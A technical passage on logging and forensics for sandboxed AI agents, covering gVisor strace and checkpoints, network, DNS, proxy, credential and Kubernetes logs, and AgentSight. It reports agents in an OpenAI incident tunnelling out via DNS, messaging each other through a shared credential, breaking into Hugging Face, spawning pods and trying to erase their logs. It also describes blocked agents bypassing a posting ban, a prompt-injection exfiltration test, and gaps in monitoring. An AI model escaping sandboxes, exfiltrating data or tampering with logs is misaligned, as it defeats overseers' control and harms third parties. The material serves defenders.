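gVisor can also write every system call to a text file. The feature is named after strace, a Linux tool that prints the calls a program makes. According to gVisor's *Debugging*, operators turn it on with the flags --debug and --strace, and choose a location with --debug-log. The program's calls appear in the file whose name ends in .boot. Another flag, --log-packets, helps with network problems.

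Strace logs don't need a monitor or a list of trace points, which makes them attractive for reproducing a problem. They can also contain some of the data passed in a call, so a log might show the API key in the text of the report. Anyone who keeps these logs has to protect them as carefully as the key.

Strace logs are too large for most operators to keep permanently. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's heavier test job, a runc container made about 9,000 system calls each time it loaded two Python libraries. At an assumed 300 bytes per call, that is 2.7 megabytes of log for one short command, or 27 gigabytes for 10,000 such commands. In the gVisor request *Enable/Disable strace from sentry with `runsc debug`* (2019), a developer complained about the size of the logs and asked for a way to switch strace on and off in a running sandbox. The request was still open in July 2026. gVisor's developers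 intend to replace strace logging with a third sink for the event stream, but had not built it by September 2025.

Log entries can also be lost if several sandboxes share one fixed log file, because they write to it at the same time and garble each other's entries. The operator can prevent this by including %ID%, a variable that stands for the sandbox's ID, in the file name. The operator can also register a second copy of the runtime with the debug flags and use it only for containers under investigation. That copy should not include --profile, which is used to measure performance, because that flag loosens the Sentry's seccomp filter.

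### Checkpoints as evidence

All these logs record an incident only if someone turned them on beforehand. An operator who notices strange behavior can also save a copy of the running sandbox with `runsc checkpoint`, which does not have to be turned on in advance. gVisor's *Blog* lists the contents of a checkpoint as every process, open file and socket, and the program's memory.

By default, gVisor stops a container's processes after saving a checkpoint, so an operator investigating a program can stop it and preserve its state in one step. Killing the container would destroy its memory and any files in the temporary layer. A monitor that automatically kills suspicious containers could therefore checkpoint them instead when a brief delay is acceptable.

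An investigator can restore the checkpoint in a new container, even on another machine, and inspect it there. gVisor's developers have made restoring much faster. In the November 2026 tests on the blog, the time to restore a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory fell from 5,106 to 939 milliseconds when reading from a slow disk, and from 651 to 71 milliseconds when the host already had the files in memory.

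The speed helps investigators less than it helps platforms that pause idle agents and wake them on demand. But such a platform may already have a checkpoint from every pause, and if it keeps them for a few days, an investigator can compare the sandbox before and after the incident. Storage limits how many checkpoints it can keep. Pausing 88 agents with 2 GiB of memory each would produce up to 176 GiB each time, though the real figure should be lower because gVisor leaves out memory pages that contain only zeros.

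Restoring a sandbox also resumes its program, so the investigator should first make a copy to work on and cut off its network access from outside the sandbox. According to gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore*, the sandbox's clock jumps forward to the present, so timers that expired in the meantime go off immediately. The new machine's processor must support every feature that gVisor had enabled on the old one. Under host networking, connections open at the checkpoint fail after the restore.

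Since April 2026, gVisor has saved checkpoints without compression by default (Ranjan, 2026, *Changing runsc checkpoint compression default*). An investigator should therefore be able to search the saved memory for known text, such as an API key or the address of an attacker's server, without restoring the checkpoint and running hostile code. The change also splits a checkpoint into several files, so the operator has to keep the whole directory. Anyone who can read that directory can read the secrets that were in memory.

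A checkpoint captures one moment. It would show a program still holding the stolen key, but a program that uploaded the key and exited an hour earlier may have left no trace. Mounted folders are on the host and may change after the checkpoint, so the operator should copy them at the same time. Because the Sentry helps save its own state, a checkpoint of a hijacked sandbox is no more trustworthy than the sandbox's events.

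Checkpoints can also interfere with the event stream. gVisor's checkpoint instructions don't cover trace sessions, and the `--leave-running` option keeps a program running after a checkpoint by restoring it immediately. A platform that regularly pauses its agents should run `runsc trace list` after a restore to confirm that the session still exists.

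## What logs at the network and credential boundary add

A hijacked Sentry can falsify both gVisor's event stream and a checkpoint, so an operator also needs records that do not come from the Sentry. The operator can collect these at the sandbox's boundary by logging the packets and requests it sends, the credentials it uses and the commands it receives. Software outside the sandbox writes these logs, so they look much the same under runc, gVisor or a microVM, and an attacker who controls only the sandbox's kernel cannot rewrite them.

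*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. Every outbound connection, use of a secret and change to the project must go through a program on the host, which first has a separate signing program approve and record it. If the signing program stops responding, nothing new can run or connect.

Ghosh puts no monitor inside the guest, so processes there leave no records of their own. A script that runs a hundred commands produces one command record, plus records of whatever those commands do at the exits. The system passed all 13 scripted end-to-end checks, but Ghosh has not yet tested it against a capable agent trying to escape. It does not run on gVisor, though gVisor operators can collect most of the same records with ordinary tools.

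### Packet and flow logs

A gVisor sandbox normally has its own virtual network device, which carries all its outside traffic. A packet capture on that device copies the packets. A flow log records only each connection's addresses, ports and times, and usually the number of bytes sent in each direction. Neither records connections over the sandbox's loopback address.

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, which hides the contents from both kinds of log. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look like a connection to an address on port 443. Byte counts help a little, since an installation mostly receives data and an upload mostly sends it. But adding a 50-character API key to a 40-kilobyte report makes the upload only about 0.1% larger.

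A flow log can identify the sandbox but not the process inside it. The operator has to collect the log before the host replaces the sandbox's address with its own, and record which sandbox had each address and when, because a busy platform soon reuses addresses. Under host networking, the sandbox has no network device of its own, so the log can't identify the sandbox either.

### DNS logs

Before a program connects to a named server, it normally looks up the server's address through DNS. A log of these lookups supplies names that a flow log lacks, which helps because many websites can share one address. The log shows that something in the sandbox looked up a name, but not whether it connected or what it sent. It also misses programs that already have the numeric address, because they make no lookup.

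DNS lookups can also carry data, since the program chooses the name it looks up. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by tunneling through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover. Operators should send all lookups through a server they control and log them, even when they block other traffic. Very long names, or thousands of different names under one domain, would be worth an alert.

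### Egress proxies

An egress proxy is a server that handles all outbound traffic and can permit, refuse and log each request. Its log is the most informative network record, as long as the sandbox has no other route out. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents behind a proxy that allowed 205 domains. A firewall rule rejected any traffic from the agent's user account, including its child processes, that bypassed the proxy. An operator cannot copy that rule directly to gVisor, because the sandbox's users exist only in the Sentry's records, and must apply the rule to the sandbox's network device instead.

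A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can log the server's name, the port, the time and the volume. To log more, it has to end the encrypted connection itself, using a certificate that the sandboxed programs trust, and open a second connection to the real server. It can then log the method, address and contents of every request. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) works this way and can apply different rules to different pages of one site. It also has an audit mode, which allows requests that a policy would refuse but logs them. An operator could run a few typical tasks in that mode before enforcing a strict policy.

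Decryption stops some programs from working because they accept only a particular certificate, as Ghosh notes. If the proxy stores the contents of requests, its log will also hold any secrets the agent sends.

When several sandboxes share a host, the proxy must also identify which one sent each request. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each sandbox a random token, which the sandbox must present with every connection so that it cannot pass as another. Like a flow log, the proxy's log does not identify the process that made the request.

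Data theft is hardest to spot when the upload goes to a permitted site, because the log records the upload but the site's name doesn't mark it as theft. Logging only the requests meant for sending data is not enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that the blocked agents found a wiki that accepted changes through ordinary read requests. Some package services also fetch files from other sites on request, and the proxy's log then records the package service but not necessarily the site the files came from.

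### Logs of credential use

A service that accepts a credential can log each use of it, regardless of which program sent the request or what network route it took. In the running example, the reporting service could record every request made with the customer's API key. The first sign of theft would probably be a request in that log from an address that does not belong to the operator. The log would not show when the script read the key file. The operator also depends on the service to keep such a log and share it.

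The operator can link these entries to an agent only if each agent has its own credential. Narasimha recommends giving every agent a separate identity and short-lived cloud credentials, so that the cloud provider's audit log shows which agent acted. When an agent works on behalf of a user, its token can include both identities.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, many of the company's research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Agents used the credential to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, and later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. A log entry that names only a shared credential does not identify the agent responsible. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July 2026, before the break-in.

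Identity and credential records also helped uncover the incident. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a search for open services on other machines). Responders traced it to the evaluation but saw no need to stop the run. Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 19, an alert about unusual identity-related API calls led OpenAI to investigate and stop the evaluations. The next day, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The match helped the two companies realize they were probably looking at the same incident.

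The operator can also keep the real key out of the sandbox. In Ghosh's system, the script receives a placeholder. When the script contacts the right server, the proxy puts the real key into one header of the request. It logs the key's name and the server, but never the key's value. In traffic it reads, the proxy also blocks the placeholder from leaving in any other position. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar credential proxy for healthcare agents, adopted after an audit found 12 API keys in a shell startup file.

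With this arrangement, the injected instruction in the running example could put only a useless placeholder into the report. The operator also gets a record of each legitimate use of the credential. However, the proxy must decrypt traffic to the reporting service to replace the placeholder with the real credential.

### Kubernetes audit logs

Kubernetes can log every request to its API server, the program through which people and software create or change pods. Each entry identifies the requester. An agent's script ordinarily has no Kubernetes token, so the log mainly covers the platform around it, such as who created a sandbox and when they deleted it. If the operator also stores request contents, the log shows which runtime and mounts the pod's configuration specified. An investigator could then check months later whether someone had left out runtimeClassName.

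When a platform starts commands through the Kubernetes API, the Kubernetes audit log also records those requests, but not the resulting processes. Narasimha explains that if an agent makes requests under a user's identity (impersonation), the log can name both the agent and the user. A request made under a code sandbox's own identity deserves an alert, because the sandbox should not be making any. In the July incident, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six pods that its models had created, and an audit log can record that kind of pod creation.

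### The agent program's own record

The control software around the model can log the user's request, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result. These are the only records that show why the agent ran a command.

eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29* warns that logs under an agent's control can be incomplete, disabled or modified. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* (2026) notes that telemetry from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is self-reported and has gaps when the agent runs without a user present. The models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs, though OpenAI found that none of the observed attempts altered the logs its graders and monitors use.

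The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the control software and its log outside the sandbox that runs the scripts. A proxy between the agent program and the model can keep a second record. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) sends every call to the model through such a proxy, mainly to check messages for prompt injections. If the proxy also stores the messages, the operator can see which tool calls the model requested even if the agent program omits them, but can't prove from those messages alone that the commands ran.

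### One command, many effects

A tool-call log may contain a single entry for "run the tests", although the tests start dozens of programs and download packages. In Ghosh's demonstration, 7 commands led to 39 outbound connections. *AgentLoupe* describes a more serious gap: an agent sets up a scheduled job that opens a connection to an attacker an hour later. The tool-call log contains the step that created the job but not the connection. An egress proxy would record the connection whenever it happened, but not which earlier step caused it.

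*AgentSight* tries to connect an agent's steps with their effects automatically:

1. Probes on the functions that encrypt and decrypt TLS traffic copy the agent's conversation with the model as plain text.
2. Other probes in the host kernel record program starts, file openings and connections by the agent and its child processes.
3. A program links each model reply to the actions that follow. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names, web addresses or commands match.
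4. A second language model reads the linked events and looks for suspicious behavior.

In one test, a hidden instruction in a web page made a coding agent send the system's password file to another server. *AgentSight* recorded the attack from the first download to the upload and condensed 521 events into 37. A second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task.

The developers measured the slowdown on three tasks, with three runs each. *AgentLoupe* later repeated the comparison on similar tasks with five runs, a newer model and a different machine:

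| Task | Time without AgentSight | Time with AgentSight | Overhead | Overhead in AgentLoupe's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compile a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Average | | | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The averages match, but results for individual tasks differ. With so few runs and varying model response times, differences of a percentage point or two between tasks mean little. A few percent seems a fair estimate of the overhead for agents that run directly on Linux.

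### AgentSight and gVisor

If the agent's scripts run in gVisor, *AgentSight* would lose most of the events from its second step, because the probes that collect them are in the host kernel. It should still capture the conversation with the model if the control software runs on the host, but it may not if the whole agent is inside the sandbox.

*Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer, 2026) explains that Linux installs this type of probe when the kernel maps a program's file into memory, so the kernel never installs it if other software copies the code into memory directly. The paper covers protected hardware enclaves and library operating systems, but gVisor raises a similar problem because the Sentry manages the sandboxed program's memory. A TLS library that the agent installs during a session is in the sandbox's temporary layer,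 so the host has no separate library file to attach a probe to. Libraries from the original container image may behave differently, but nobody appears to have published a test.

gVisor's event stream could replace the missing kernel events, but a developer would have to adapt the matching to the sandbox's own process IDs and clock. There appears to be no published tool that does this. A platform can get much of the benefit by giving every tool call an ID and matching it to gVisor's events by time and parent process.

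### The API key and the upload

For steps 1 and 5 of the example script, the logs would contain the following if the script has the real key:

| Record | Reading the key | Uploading the report | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow log | Nothing | Addresses, port, time and usually volume | Sandbox |
| DNS log | Nothing | Server's name, if the script looked it up | Sandbox |
| Proxy without decryption | Nothing | Server's name, time and volume | Sandbox |
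| Proxy with decryption | Nothing | Method, full address and contents | Sandbox |
| Reporting service's log | Nothing until someone uses the key | An upload made with the key | Sandbox, if the key is unique to it |
| Kubernetes audit log | Nothing | Nothing | Whoever created the sandbox |
| Tool-call log | The command that started the script | The same command | Agent's step |

Only the decrypting proxy and the reporting service receive the report's contents, so only they could detect the stolen key, and they would have to search for it. Ghosh's proxy searches for known secrets in plain text and several common encodings, but such a search cannot find a secret that nobody has registered, such as a password the script finds in a project file.

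### A minimal set of records

The network and credential logs say nothing about files or processes inside the sandbox. An operator who wants to cover file, process and network actions therefore needs gVisor's event stream as well. This set is about as small as it can be:

| Record | What it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and model replies, stored outside the sandbox | The reason for each command | Control software that logs every command |
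| gVisor events for new processes, program starts, file openings, deletions and connections | File and process actions, and the process behind each connection | A Sentry that no attacker controls, and a monitor that keeps up |
| Egress proxy log | What left the sandbox and where it went | Network rules that close every other route, and decryption if the contents matter |
| Log of credential use | Use of a key, including by a thief elsewhere | A separate credential for each sandbox, and a service that keeps logs |
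| Host alerts on gVisor's own processes | Signs that someone has taken over the Sentry | An intact host kernel |

Every record needs the sandbox's ID, a time from a clock outside the sandbox, and a copy on another machine.

These records depend on different software, so the operator can check them against one another. If the Sentry reports a successful connection to an outside address but the proxy has no matching entry, the sandbox may have a route that the network rules should have blocked. If the proxy logs a request but the Sentry reported no connection that could have carried it, the event stream has lost data or an attacker may control the Sentry.
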